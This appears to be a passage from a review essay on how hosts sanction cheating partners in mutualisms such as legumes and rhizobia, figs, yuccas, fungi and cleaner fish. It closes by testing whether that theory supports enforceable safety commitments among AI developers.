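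In all three treatments the nodules were pale because they had little leghaemoglobin. Levels of sugars such as sucrose fell. Succinic acid, one of the small acids that feed bacteroids, also fell, though not significantly under argon. Starch built up in much of the nodule when the bacteria carried the disabled gene, whereas healthy nodules had a narrow band of starch and almost none in the zone where fixation takes place.

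Only the starch lets this experiment distinguish a targeted penalty from a general carbon shortage. All the bacteria on each plant failed to fix nitrogen, so the whole plant was short of it and might have had little carbon to send to its nodules. But carbon did reach the nodules, and it stayed in the plant's cells as starch. Chen and colleagues suggest that the plant stores the carbon instead of passing it to the bacteria.

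The plant's proteins changed too. Chen and colleagues found that 176 plant proteins normally abundant in nodules fell in most of the treatments, including leghaemoglobins and the peptides that turn bacteria into bacteroids. Another 117, normally scarce in nodules, rose, including proteins that plants use against disease and enzymes that help build tougher cell walls. Proteins that mark ageing nodules also rose. One regulator of immunity gained a phosphate group at a site whose counterpart in thale cress, a common laboratory plant, confers resistance to disease.

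The bacteria changed in parallel. They made less nitrogenase, less of the transporter that brings in the plant's small acids, and fewer of the enzymes that burn them. They made more proteins for taking up sugar, swimming and dividing, which suit life in the soil. A stress-signalling protein also switched on, perhaps because their surroundings had become more acidic. Chen and colleagues conclude that the plant and the bacteria each withdraw from the partnership in response to the other's withdrawal.

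Even so, most of the bacteria were still alive after three weeks, judging by a dye that enters only cells with damaged membranes. It is unclear how much the plant's defences add to the effect of losing carbon and oxygen. In one set of plants, just a week of argon after two weeks of ordinary growth was enough to produce the chemical changes.

Nobody yet knows how the plant senses that a nodule is fixing too little nitrogen. Chen and colleagues think it probably relies on the compounds in which plants first store fixed nitrogen, such as the amino acid glutamine. Glutamine was low in nodules that fixed nothing. But it was high in well-fertilised plants, whose nodules also shut down, so low glutamine cannot be the only trigger. Underwood and colleagues suggest that the plant compares a signal from each nodule with one from the whole plant, and speculate that a nitrate sensor and an enzyme that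 promotes malate production are involved. Underwood and Poole propose looking for a mutant pea that cannot impose the penalty, which would provide a strong test.

### Two strains in one nodule

A poor strain might escape the penalty by sharing a nodule with a good one. Shared nodules are common. Underwood and colleagues cite rates above 20%, and estimates for soybeans in the field range from 12% to 32%. DNA fingerprinting has shown that shared nodules are also common in wild lupines.

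The strains occupy separate sectors of the nodule, and each infected plant cell contains only one strain. A plant could therefore, in principle, cut off the cells that house the poor strain and keep feeding the rest. Researchers found that cells with an ineffective strain died earlier than their neighbours in *Lotus japonicus*, its wild relative *Acmispon strigosus* and the sensitive plant *Mimosa pudica*. In soybean, however, another group found no significant difference between the chemical profiles of the two kinds of sector.

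Underwood and colleagues ran the first test of this kind in peas, using nodules that contained both a nitrogen-fixing strain and a non-fixer. At 28 days the two strains had similar numbers of bacteroids, and their undifferentiated cells were about the same size. Some shared nodules were healthy throughout. In others, plant cells had burst, and those containing the fixer were as likely to burst as those containing the non-fixer.

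The sample was only 21 nodules, so the study could have missed a small effect. Both estimates suggested a slight penalty on the non-fixer, though the difference in cell size narrowly missed statistical significance. That difference was less than a fifth of the gap between bacteria in shared nodules and bacteria in nodules with the good strain alone. If peas do penalise single cells, the effect is small compared with their penalty on whole nodules.

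The plant seems to treat a shared nodule like one that fixes an intermediate amount of nitrogen. Shared nodules held about 7 million fewer bacteroids than nodules with only the good strain, and about 0.7 million more than those with only the non-fixer. Underwood and colleagues conclude that a cheater gains little by sharing a nodule with a good strain, because the plant penalises the whole nodule when a large share of its bacteria are cheaters.

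A few cheaters in a good nodule may go unpenalised. If a shared nodule's output is the average of its occupants', a nodule in which a tenth of the bacteroids fix nothing would still produce 90% of the best output, and nobody has shown that peas respond to so small a gap. Penalising the whole nodule also does nothing to reverse a cheater's advantage over its companion. At 28 days, a shared nodule contained about 190,000 more undifferentiated cells of the non-fixer than of the good strain. Underwood and colleagues do not know why, and did not follow the two strains to day 56, when the count would show which left more survivors.

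The two strains' success is difficult to measure. *Policing the legume-Rhizobium symbiosis* abandoned staining for shared pea nodules because the fixing strain seemed to occupy 31% of the nodule with one marker and 75% with the other. *Managing Friends and Foes*, which drew on 13,219 nodules from wild and domesticated peas, conflicts with the 2026 result. It reports sanctions within shared nodules, which weakened when aphids attacked the plants, while sanctions between nodules persisted. It therefore remains unclear whether peas can penalise one strain inside a nodule, and the answer may depend on other stresses on the plant.

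In the same experiments, when each plant had only one strain, the fixer's nodules were 21% larger than the non-fixer's, a gap that feedback through a better-fed plant might explain. When plants had both strains, the fixer's nodules were 35% larger than in single-strain plants and the non-fixer's were 20% smaller. By these figures, the fixer's nodules were about twice as large as the non-fixer's when plants had both.

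### Weak selection at entry

These penalties matter more because peas do little to keep poor strains out. In Underwood and Poole's experiment with different ratios, the middling strain's share of the nodules matched its share of the inoculum almost exactly (slope 0.99). The earlier finding that peas form nodules equally with fixing and non-fixing versions of one strain supports this.

Some older studies inferred that legumes choose better nitrogen fixers at entry. *Policing the legume-Rhizobium symbiosis* points out that the strains in those studies also differed in other genes, so the plants may have responded to those differences instead.

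Crops in the field also form many nodules with poor strains. Farmers often add selected rhizobia to their seed or soil, but *Competition, Nodule Occupancy, and Persistence of Inoculant Strains* (Mendoza-Suárez, Andersen and colleagues, 2021) reports that these often lose the competition for nodules to native strains that fix less nitrogen. Success at entry depends on abilities that have little to do with fixing nitrogen. Root hairs admit bacteria for only a few hours at a given place, so strains do well if they reach the root early, attach firmly and use the compounds it releases. Some also make toxins that kill competitors. Much of the evidence comes from laboratory work with liquid cultures, where swimming helps more than it does in soil, so it is uncertain how much each ability matters in the field.

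Bacteria that give the right entry signal may still be poor partners. Walker and colleagues describe a line of barrel medic that forms ordinary-looking nodules with a strain called Rm41 but gets no nitrogen from it. Another widely studied strain fixes nitrogen in some barrel medic plants, but much less efficiently than the species' natural partners.

Rhizobia can even enter nodules without giving the signal. In *Applying Reversible Mutations of Nodulation and Nitrogen-Fixation Genes to Study Social Cheating*, Ling, Zheng and colleagues (2013) deleted a gene that rhizobia need to make the signal. On common beans, the altered bacteria formed no nodules alone. When mixed with the original strain, they followed it into about 30% of nodules, but had only about a tenth as many cells there as the original strain.

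### Contrary results from beans and alfalfa

Ling and colleagues also made bean rhizobia that could not fix nitrogen, by disabling the gene that switches fixation on. These bacteria did well, contrary to what the evidence from soybeans and peas would predict. Alone on a plant, they formed as many nodules as the original strain, of about the same weight. When the two strains were mixed in equal numbers, about 48% of the nodules contained only the non-fixing bacteria, and fewer than 15% contained only the original. In the shared nodules, the non-fixers outnumbered the original by more than two to one.

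The researchers also built a version of the mutation that could reverse itself, to see whether the plant would favour bacteria that regained the ability to fix nitrogen. Only about 8% had regained it after 30 days, whether or not the original strain was present, which suggests the plant did little to favour them. Oddly, plants with both strains had as much nitrogenase activity as plants with the original alone. Ling and colleagues suggest that the original strain may have fixed more nitrogen to make up the deficit, sparing its nodule a penalty, but they did not test this.

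Several details weaken this result as evidence against sanctions. The disabled gene controls many others, so the mutation may have changed more than fixation. The team soaked the seedlings in a dense suspension of bacteria, which can make shared nodules more common. They also stopped after 30 days, and suggest that a penalty might appear later. In peas, the number of living undifferentiated bacteria fell only between days 28 and 56, so the team may have counted the bacteria in beans too early. But penalised pea nodules were already smaller by day 16, while the bean nodules were no smaller at day 30.

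Alfalfa is another exception. Underwood and Poole cite a 2025 report by Brar and colleagues that non-fixing bacteria can escape sanctions in alfalfa nodules and grow there as parasites. Chen and colleagues found a broad response to non-fixing bacteria in barrel medic, a close relative of alfalfa, so a legume doesn't necessarily penalise these bacteria just because a related species does.

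## Partner control in fungi, figs, yuccas and cleaner fish, and why cheating persists

Legumes are well placed to penalise their partners. A pea feeds all the rhizobia in its nodules, and a strain that loses this carbon cannot get it from another plant. Other hosts have less control, because they fail to detect the harm a partner does or because the partner can go elsewhere. Comparing hosts shows which conditions a penalty depends on.

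### Yuccas and hidden eggs

Only yucca moths pollinate yuccas. A female lays her eggs in a flower and pollinates it, and her larvae later eat some of the seeds. She could leave more offspring by laying more eggs, but the plant would then lose more seeds. In 1994 Olle Pellmyr and C. J. Huth reported that yuccas were much less likely to keep flowers that held many eggs, and more likely to keep flowers that had received many pollinations. When a flower drops, all the eggs and larvae inside it die. The plant loses little by dropping these flowers, since it turns fewer than a fifth of its flowers into fruit anyway.

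The plant responds to wounded ovules (immature seeds), not to the eggs themselves, so a moth that wounds none can avoid the penalty. Segraves (2003), in *Understanding Stability in Mutualisms*, studied one such moth, *Tegeticula cassandra*, which is found in Florida and Georgia. It places its eggs just under the surface of the flower's style, while its widespread relative *T. yuccasella* pierces the ovary wall and wounds ovules as it lays. *T. cassandra* lays an average of 6.7 eggs per flower, against 2.9 for *T. yuccasella*. Each surviving *T. cassandra* larva eats about 15% of the seeds in a fruit, so the larvae in an average flower would eat all the seeds if every egg survived, but only 5–11% do.

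Segraves tested whether dry air or predators kill the rest. Mesh bags around single flowers made the air inside slightly more humid, and rings of sticky material on some flower stalks kept ants away. More *T. cassandra* survived in the bags, but keeping ants out made no difference. Neither treatment affected *T. yuccasella*, whose eggs lie deeper. The bags also changed the light and wind, so humidity may not be the whole explanation. Still, the plant's known penalty doesn't affect *T. cassandra*, and conditions around the flower do much to limit its numbers. In a damper place the same moth might take far more seeds.

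*Re-evaluating the role of selective abscission in moth/yucca mutualisms* found that flower drop killed 95.5% of moth eggs in another yucca species, *Yucca kanabensis*. Even a death rate this high discourages moths from laying many eggs in one flower only if crowded flowers drop more often than others.

### Figs and wasps without pollen

A fig is hollow, with flowers on the inside. A female wasp enters, pollinates some of the flowers, lays eggs in others and dies inside the fig. Each flower produces either a seed or a wasp, and the young females carry pollen to another tree.

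Jandér and Herre (2010), in *Host sanctions and pollinator cheating in the fig tree–fig wasp mutualism*, compared six fig species near the Panama Canal. Two are pollinated passively. The trees produce so much pollen that the wasps leave covered in it. The other four produce much less, and their wasps have to gather it with their front legs, carry it in pockets on their bodies and spread it on the flowers of the next fig. Spreading it takes 2–5% of a wasp's time in that fig.

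The researchers produced wasps without pollen by opening nearly ripe figs and removing the male flowers before the females emerged. They bagged many figs to keep other wasps out and put one wasp, with or without pollen, into each. They then counted the figs that each tree dropped and the offspring that emerged from the rest. The penalty in the table is the share of expected offspring that a wasp lost by carrying no pollen. For comparison, the researchers recorded how often wild wasps arrived without pollen and how often a wasp had a fig to herself.

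| Fig species | Pollination | Penalty | Wild wasps without pollen | Wasps alone in a fig |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Ficus popenoei* | Active | 33% | 5% | 7% |
| *F. obtusifolia* | Active | 56% | 1% | 71% |
| *F. nymphaefolia* | Active | 84% | 0.3% | 24% |
| *F. citrifolia* | Active | 99.9% | 0.3% | 52% |
| *F. maxima* and *F. insipida* | Passive | None detected | 0% | Not compared |

Among the four actively pollinated species, wasps without pollen were more common where the penalty was weaker, even after the researchers accounted for the species' shared ancestry. But four species is a small sample, and because they differ in other ways, the comparison cannot show that weaker penalties caused the difference.

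One of those differences is how many wasps share a fig. Jandér and Herre suggest that if a tree responds to a whole fig, a wasp without pollen can benefit from pollination by the others. In *F. popenoei* 93% of wasps share a fig, which could explain why so many carry no pollen. The other species don't fit this explanation as well. If sharing always protected a wasp, its expected loss would be the penalty multiplied by the chance of being alone, or about 40% in *F. obtusifolia* and 20% in *F. nymphaefolia*. Yet wasps without pollen are about three times as common in *F. obtusifolia*. Jandér and Herre found no significant link between being alone and the frequency of these wasps.

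A cheating wasp may escape sanctions even when it is alone in a fig, because trees keep some unpollinated figs. Wang, Dunn and Sun (2014) reported in *Discriminative host sanctions in a fig-wasp mutualism* that cheats reproduced in these figs, though with smaller broods.

Passively pollinated figs don't need to penalise wasps, because their wasps cannot easily avoid carrying pollen, but the trees have to make a great deal of it. Actively pollinated figs need less pollen, but they need a way to penalise wasps that don't collect it.

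Neither arrangement stops a wasp that does pollinate from laying eggs in too many flowers. In one Asian fig, *Interference Competition and High Temperatures Reduce the Virulence of Fig Wasps* found that summer heat killed wasps before they could use many flowers. In winter, wasps that shared a fig shortened one another's lives. The tree keeps the fig's entrance open long enough for several wasps to get in, so crowding limits the damage in winter, when heat does not. *A Role for Parasites in Stabilising the Fig-Pollinator Mutualism* (Dunn, Segar and colleagues, 2008) proposed that parasites also help limit the damage.

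### Roots and fungi that trade both ways

Arbuscular mycorrhizal fungi live in plant roots and trade phosphorus for carbon. Each fungus can connect to several plants, and a plant usually hosts several fungi, so either side can favour a better partner.

Toby Kiers and colleagues tested this in 2011 with barrel medic and three species of fungus, one of which supplied phosphorus more readily than the others. According to MykoWeb's *Fair Trade Fungi*, they gave the plants carbon dioxide containing a heavier form of carbon and traced that carbon into the RNA of each fungus. The plants sent more carbon to the species that supplied phosphorus more readily, and the fungi increased the supply of nutrients only to roots that provided more carbohydrate. Kiers's team concluded that neither side could enslave the other and that rewards in both directions kept the mutualism stable. Discover contrasted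 the fungi with rhizobia, which cannot retaliate when a plant cuts their oxygen.

A later review, *Digging Deeper* (2020), discusses pines and the different type of fungus that grows on their roots. Root tips with more nitrogen received more of the plant's carbon, as the theory of mutual rewards predicts, but so did nitrogen-rich tips that had no fungus. The pine may simply send carbon wherever it finds nitrogen. A fungus that supplied more nitrogen would still receive more carbon, so the incentive to cooperate remains. But the plant may be unable to tell whether the nitrogen came from the fungus or from rich soil, so a fungus that happened to grow in a rich patch could receive carbon for nitrogen it did not supply.

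In one experiment on light, the strength of plants' preference for the more beneficial fungus depended on their resources above ground. The two partners are also not equally dependent on each other. *Plant choice between arbuscular mycorrhizal fungal species*, a 2024 study, notes that these fungi get carbon only from their hosts, while plants can also take up phosphorus directly. In that study, choosing between fungi increased the plants' phosphorus uptake, so preferring one fungus benefits the plant whether or not that preference evolved to control cheating.

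### Clients that leave, chase or watch

The partners in a cleaning mutualism are separate animals, and either can leave. The cleaner wrasse, *Labroides dimidiatus*, is a small reef fish that eats parasites from the skin of larger fish, known as clients, which visit it at a fixed cleaning station. The cleaner prefers to eat the client's protective mucus. A bite of mucus harms the client and often makes it jolt visibly, so observers can estimate how often cleaners cheat by counting jolts. To get good service, a client has to make the cleaner eat parasites instead of the mucus it prefers.

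How a client responds to a bite depends on its alternatives. Clients that range over several cleaning stations tend to swim off and visit another cleaner next time. Clients with small territories may have only one station within reach, and some of them chase the cleaner instead. In experiments published in 2002 and 2005, Redouan Bshary and Alexandra Grutter found that cleaners behaved better towards clients that had chased them. When a roaming client leaves, the cleaner loses a meal and the client loses little. Chasing takes some effort, which benefits the client only if it returns to the same cleaner.

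Clients also respond to how a cleaner treats other clients. In experiments published by Bshary and Grutter in 2006, clients spent more time near a cleaner they could see feeding cooperatively than near one they could not see doing so. Cleaners ate more of the food they liked less when doing so helped them attract the next client. A cleaner that bites one client can therefore lose others that it has never cheated, but it loses less by biting when no other client is watching.

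In all these cases the cleaner is the one with the opportunity to cheat. Clients that don't eat other fish have no obvious way to cheat a cleaner, while a predator could eat it. *Helping in humans and other animals* lists reciprocity, punishment, reputation and partner choice as mechanisms with experimental support in this one species. Cleaner fish are therefore the best evidence that several controls can operate together, but their overlap makes it hard to work out how much each contributes on the reef.

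### Two cleaners with one client

Cleaners often work in pairs, a larger male with a smaller female. If either one bites the client, the client leaves and both lose the meal, but only the biter gets the mucus. Bshary says in CORDIS's *Cleaner fish dish out punishment* that in theory the best strategy is to bite before your partner does. Yet pairs give clients better service than single cleaners do, and earlier work attributed the improvement to the females.

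*Punishers Benefit From Third-Party Punishment in Fish* (Raihani, Grutter and Bshary, 2010) tested whether the males were responsible. The researchers trained eight pairs to feed from acrylic plates that held fish flake and prawn, which the fish prefer. Eating flake represented removing parasites, and eating prawn represented biting the client. As soon as a fish ate prawn, the researchers took the plate away, as if the client had left, and offered a second plate 60 seconds later.

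Males chased females more often when the females had caused the plate to disappear. After a chase, females were less likely to eat prawn from the second plate and ate more flake for each prawn, so the males got more to eat. When a partition prevented the male from chasing, females that had cheated the first time were just as likely to cheat again, and the males ate no more than before. This rules out the possibility that females simply learned from losing the plate.

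The study used eight captive pairs and plastic clients, so it shows that punishment can work between cleaners, but not how much of the good service on a reef depends on it. There is less doubt about the male's motive. Clients get better treatment, but he punishes to protect his own food, as the lead author, Nichola Raihani, explained in *Reluctant hero?* (2010).

This is punishment in a stricter sense than when a plant cuts its partner's carbon supply. *Punishment*, a 2019 review, uses a definition in which the punisher accepts a temporary loss and recovers it later because the target behaves better towards it. The male cleaner spends some effort punishing the female and recovers the loss at the next plate, so he has good reason to carry out the threat as long as they will feed together again.

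The male's punishment of the female also depends on the client being able to leave. If clients stayed after a bite, the male would lose much less when a female cheated, and he would gain little by chasing her. Of the mutualisms described here, this one is most like a group of companies that compete with one another and depend on the same customers' trust. The cleaners police one another only because the client, who is outside their group, can withhold something they both want.

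Males often bite clients too, but females never punish them for it, according to Earthdive's *Punishment pays for cleaners*. Although the male is larger, his advantage may not last because females can change sex and challenge him, a threat that Raihani's team planned to study next. A later experiment, reported in Australian Geographic's *Fish dish out punishment to fit the crime*, found that males adjust punishment to the severity of the offence.

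*Female cleaner fish cooperate more with unfamiliar males* studied 12 established pairs in each of two years to examine whether a shared future makes punishment more or less likely. A male might punish a familiar female more because he will benefit for longer, or less because he depends on her and hurting her also hurts him. The females' greater cooperation with unfamiliar males fits the second idea, but it does not prove that males are gentler with their own partners.

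In 2021, *Cleaner fish are sensitive to what their partners can and cannot see* reported an experiment in which the male was behind either a clear or an opaque partition while the female fed, and was released if she cheated. If females take account of what the male can see, as the paper reports, a penalty that depends on him seeing the female cheat deters cheating less when he is out of sight.

### Why poor partners persist

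Poor partners are common, even though controls like these ought to eliminate cheaters in time. One reason is that control becomes less useful as it succeeds, a problem Kevin Foster and Hanna Kokko set out in 2006. If hosts always choose good partners, the bad ones disappear, and a host that keeps choosing then spends resources on a skill it no longer needs.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a host loses 1 unit of fitness by checking partners and 20 by accepting a bad one. Checking is worthwhile only while more than one partner in 20 is bad. Below that level, hosts that accept anyone leave more descendants, so checking becomes rarer and bad partners spread again. In Foster and Kokko's model, a steady supply of new cheaters, from mutation or from elsewhere, keeps choice beneficial, so a low level of cheating helps to keep cooperation stable.

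The problem is smaller where control uses almost none of the host's resources. Plants drop unpollinated flowers anyway, and Jandér and Herre think that figs penalise wasps with a modified version of this response. A host that keeps such a mechanism for other reasons will still have it when cheaters return.

Hosts can fail to detect cheaters even when punishing them would do the host little harm, as with *T. cassandra*. Sharing a fig or nodule with cooperators can shield cheaters from a penalty on the whole structure, and it can also weaken a test at entry. Ling and colleagues gave bean rhizobia a reversible fault in a gene for the signal that opens the root. In nodules that these bacteria formed on their own, about 97% or more had regained the working gene, compared with under 3% of those grown outside the plant. When they shared a nodule with the original strain, far fewer had regained it,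 because the other strain's signal let them in.

A host has less use for good partners when it can get what they provide elsewhere. In 2015, Dylan Weese and colleagues compared rhizobia from Michigan fields that had received nitrogen fertiliser for 22 years with rhizobia from unfertilised plots nearby. Clover grown with bacteria from the fertilised soil produced 17–30% less plant matter. This is probably because well-fertilised plants trade less with rhizobia, so a strain gains less by fixing nitrogen well, though fertiliser also changes the soil in other ways.

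### Are true cheaters common?

Megan Frederickson, who co-wrote the contract-theory paper on sanctions, doubts that cheating threatens mutualisms as much as theory predicts. In a 2013 review of yuccas, figs and legumes, she argued that cheaters are too rare in these mutualisms to have caused hosts to evolve sanctions. Hosts probably had these responses already, or evolved them for other purposes. In 2017 she went further and disputed biologists' frequent assumption that mutualisms are on the verge of breakdown.

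Her case rests partly on a strict definition of a cheater as a partner that gains by supplying less. Few studies show that gain. Jandér and Herre called their wasps without pollen cheaters, but said it was unclear whether the wasps benefited or passed the trait on to their daughters. The yucca moths that no longer pollinate do take without giving, and Marr, Brock and Pellmyr (2001), in *Coexistence of mutualists and antagonists*, note that they frequently live alongside the pollinators. But these species probably arose when moths began laying eggs later, in fruit that others had already pollinated, which made their own pollinating redundant. The partnership between yuccas and moths is at least 40 million years old and has persisted despite these species.

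The long survival of a mutualism is only limited evidence that its penalties work, because we do not see the mutualisms that collapsed early. Cheaters would also be rare both if penalties worked well and if cheating seldom benefited the cheater. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need to observe what happens when the penalty varies.

In 2020, Julia Batstone, Frederickson and colleagues let rhizobia evolve for a year with one of five lines of barrel medic, which differed in how strongly they favoured better strains. The bacteria became more beneficial to the line they had evolved with, however choosy it was. This supports Frederickson's view, since cooperation improved without strong choice by the plant, but a year in controlled conditions may be too short for a cheater to arise and spread.

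The best evidence on the other side comes from wild plants in California. In 2019, Kelsey Gano-Cohen and colleagues reported that some strains of rhizobia gave their host, a small relative of bird's-foot trefoil, almost no benefit and reproduced better than helpful strains when each infected a plant alone. These strains meet the strict definition of cheating. Across the sites, the strains that helped plants least also tended to be the most common, whereas effective penalties should make them rarer. But a host infected by only one strain has no better nodules to favour, and a strain's abundance also depends on how well it survives in the soil between hosts.

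## Which parts of the comparison hold for AI developers

The argument from mutualisms to safety coalitions has four premises:

1. AI developers face the same incentive as strains of rhizobia on a shared plant. Each gains by contributing less while still benefiting from what the others do.
2. Legumes counter this incentive because the plant controls the carbon that every strain needs, and sends less of it to strains that fix little nitrogen.
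3. Some party controls something that every frontier developer needs, and can withhold it from a developer that breaks its safety commitments.
4. This penalty would be likely enough, and large enough, to outweigh what the developer gained by breaking them.

If all four premises hold, developers have a reason to keep their commitments even without good intentions. The premise about incentives is plausible, though weaker where safety also benefits the company that pays for it. The evidence on legumes is good for soybeans and peas, with exceptions in beans and alfalfa. Biology cannot show whether anyone has similar power over AI developers or would use it in time, but it does suggest what to check.

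### Earlier uses of the comparison

No published work appears to apply the theory of sanctions in mutualisms to coalitions of AI developers. Comparisons between trade in nature and human trade are older, and most have applied ideas from economics to biology, as when Weyl and colleagues used employment contracts to analyse symbiosis. Hammerstein and Noë (2016), in *Biological trade and markets*, point out that human traders can use the law to enforce a contract. Trade in nature has to be self-stabilising, meaning that each trader does best by keeping to the terms. Economists now also study contracts that are incomplete or hard to enforce, which has brought the two fields closer.

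Noë (2016), in *How do biological markets compare to the markets of economics?*, suggests that trade between plants and their root microbes could be used to test theories of trade between firms. But he restricts his comparison to exchanges between two parties and leaves out public goods. Hammerstein and Noë also describe biological market theory as a theory of pairs. They leave for later work the question of how a team admits or excludes members, whether by unanimous consent, majority vote or one leader's decision. A safety coalition is a team that produces a public good, so it falls outside the theory on both counts.

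Writers on AI have used mutualism mainly to describe relations between people and machines. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, draws on the biology of sanctions to argue that sanctioning a partner requires leverage, the ability to withhold something the partner needs. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) also concerns humans and AI systems. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, discuss selection pressures and commitment problems among AI agents rather than among the companies that build them. The work closest to the developers' problem comes from game theory. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) models competitors that promise to act safely, with either a competitor or an outside institution punishing those that break the promise.

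### Who plays the host?

A legume controls the carbon, benefits from the nitrogen and doesn't compete with its rhizobia. Four parties could take its place among AI developers.

A coalition such as the FMF can withhold whatever its members pool, such as findings, and the standing that comes with membership. But the companies it would penalise also govern it, so it would need the agreement of companies that may one day break their own commitments, whereas a pea can cut off a nodule without the bacteria's consent. *Beyond Training* (2026), which assesses ways of governing AI models while they are running, rates industry self-regulation the weakest of four settings. A self-regulatory body also cannot compel a company that stays out, or someone who adapts a model that anyone can download. The rating doesn't cover industry bodies that set up accredited laboratories or independent auditors, which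 could do better.

Developers could also act as hosts to one another, each favouring better partners as plants and root fungi do. Hammerstein and Noë describe a later model by Wyatt and colleagues in which plants and fungi divide their goods among partners in proportion to the benefits each partner provides. Natural selection can maintain this rule. A developer could follow it by sharing information about threats with each peer in proportion to what that peer shares. This would penalise a peer for sharing too little, but not for skipping safety tests, unless developers also made sharing conditional on testing.

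An outside enforcer is most like the plant, because it can withhold something that developers cannot get from one another. A regulator can refuse permission to sell, an insurer can refuse cover, a large customer can take its business elsewhere, and a supplier can stop providing chips or cloud computing. But not all of them gain by acting. A pea that cuts off a poor nodule can get more nitrogen by sending the carbon elsewhere. A chip supplier earns as much from a careless developer as from a careful one, so refusing to sell may cost it revenue for no return. An insurer that would have to pay for an accident has a better reason to act. Some suppliers are also competitors, since Google and Microsoft both build AI models and rent out computing.

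Experience in other industries also supports the use of outside pressure. Andrew King writes in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that effective self-regulation programmes discipline their members through the coercive power of non-governmental organisations or the threat of government regulation.

The public receives much of the benefit of safe AI, as the plant receives the nitrogen. It can respond to an accident by avoiding AI products or demanding new laws. But most people cannot tell which developer skipped a test, and their distrust may fall on the whole industry. The public can penalize a single company mainly through regulators and large customers. A legume both benefits from cooperation and controls the reward. In the case of AI developers, these roles mostly belong to different parties, and the party that controls the reward may not care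 enough about safety to use its power.

### Trading partners or rivals

A plant and its rhizobia trade different goods. Hammerstein and Noë expect trade to be most common between species, because species differ in what they need and can provide, and these differences also reduce competition between partners. AI developers sell similar products and need the same chips, engineers and customers, so two developers resemble two rhizobial strains on one plant more than a plant and its rhizobia.

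Strains on the same plant have no carbon to withhold from one another. Some use toxins against competitors, but these harm any vulnerable strain, however much nitrogen it fixes. AI developers also have reasons to harm a rival that have nothing to do with safety, so their accusations are less reliable than a plant's response, since a plant loses nitrogen if it cuts off a good strain.

Rivals may also choose partners for the wrong reasons. Hammerstein and Noë describe the lazuli bunting, a songbird in which established males let younger males settle at the edge of their territories and father some of the chicks that the younger males help to raise. An established male admits only the dullest young males, which his own mate is least likely to find attractive. Similarly, a coalition of rival developers might choose members that pose little commercial threat over members that are careful.

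The objection is serious, but developers have things to exchange. In 2023, 15 companies made voluntary commitments to the White House. According to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), these covered sharing information with other companies and governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. A developer that learns how someone got around a rival's safeguards can strengthen its own. Developers can also share test methods, which take effort to design but are easy to copy.

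Developers also share a reputation. In *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities*, Lenox (2004) notes that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails. This gives developers a reason to police one another, as cleaner fish that share a client do, but a coalition cannot take a shared reputation away from one member. It also cannot easily withhold test methods it has already published. It can more easily withhold threat information, but a developer that doesn't receive it may be more likely to have an accident that harms everyone's reputation. The reply therefore shows that developers can gain from cooperating, but not that they can penalise a member with little harm to themselves.

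### Six conditions for a working sanction

Hammerstein and Noë analyse a trade by asking what each trader can control, how it can assess partners, what it loses by imposing a sanction and how strong the sanction's effect is. These questions and the evidence from plants and animals suggest six conditions.

| Condition | Example from nature |
|---|---|
| Each member's performance is visible | Yucca moths that wound no ovules escape the penalty for laying too many eggs |
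| The sanctioner can withhold something of value | Rhizobia in a nodule need the plant's carbon |
| Withholding it costs the sanctioner little | Yuccas drop most of their flowers anyway |
| The member cannot get it elsewhere | A strain cannot get carbon from another plant while it is in a nodule |
| The response comes before cheating has paid | Bacteria in a pea nodule that breaks down early escape much of the penalty |
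| One lapse is survivable | A pea with a useless nodule can still get nitrogen from others |

Several of these conditions can offset one another, as an invented example shows. Suppose a developer saves s units a month by skipping tests it promised to run, and a penalty would take effect after t months. The penalty removes benefits worth L, of which the developer can replace A elsewhere, and the probability that anyone detects the breach is q. Keeping the promise pays if

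q(L − A) > st.

With s = 1, L = 6, q = 0.5 and A = 0, the expected loss is 3 units, so the penalty has to arrive within three months. If the developer can replace 4 of the 6 units elsewhere, the expected loss falls to 1 unit and the penalty has to arrive within one month. The formula assumes that the gains stop when the penalty arrives. If skipping the tests also brought in customers worth a lasting 3 units, even an immediate penalty would not deter the developer in either case.

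Some commitments are easier to check than others. Anyone can see whether a company has published a safety framework. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the twenty companies that promised to publish one at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul had not done so, so visibility alone did not make every company comply. It is harder to check whether a company tested a model properly. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that independent auditors verify such claims using deep, secure access to non-public information.

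The value of what a sanctioner can withhold may also change over time. In Mohseni's model, a penalty of a given size that humans can impose on AI matters less as the AI's output grows. By the same reasoning, a fixed penalty deters a developer less as its revenue grows.

Paper wasps nest in small groups where subordinate females help to gather food. In *Market forces influence helping behaviour in cooperatively breeding paper wasps*, researchers removed 32 nests with all their residents and released only the newest member of each. At least 24 of the 32 then joined other nests or started new ones with other females. In the same study, subordinates foraged less when they had more alternatives to their group, as biological market theory predicts. Dominant females that compete for helpers have to accept less help from each. By analogy, a safety coalition whose members can join a laxer body, or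 manage without one, may have to lower its standards to keep them.

*Game theory in biology* explains that a cheater may benefit from switching partners, because it can exploit one after another, unless partners detect cheating more effectively or switching itself puts the cheater at a disadvantage.

Sanctions work only if the other parties survive a breach and can respond to it, and this survivability condition limits what sanctions can do for AI safety. A penalty deters future breaches but does not undo the harm from the one that led to it. That is acceptable for a lapse such as a late report, but not for a breach that could cause a catastrophe. A developer willing to risk its own survival is also unlikely to fear expulsion from a coalition. To prevent catastrophic breaches, developers would need controls that act before a model can do harm, such as independent checks before release.

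### Foresight and small numbers

Companies, unlike bacteria, can foresee a penalty, so a credible threat may work without anyone carrying it out. They can also design the rules that will govern them. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) compares a firm's routines to genes but notes that routines, unlike genes, operate within deliberately designed governance structures.

Foresight also helps companies resist penalties. They can hide a breach, dispute the evidence, threaten to leave, or negotiate weaker rules before they join.

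Contracts could solve some of these problems, since a promise that a court can enforce doesn't have to be self-stabilising. But someone has to build and pay for the institutions that enforce it, which Noë notes creates another collective action problem. He also explains why a deposit doesn't secure cooperation between two animals. If the deposit is worth less than the promised service, the partner that gave it gains by breaking the promise. If it is worth more, the partner holding it has reason to keep the deposit. Companies could avoid this by giving the deposit to an independent third party, but that again requires an outsider.

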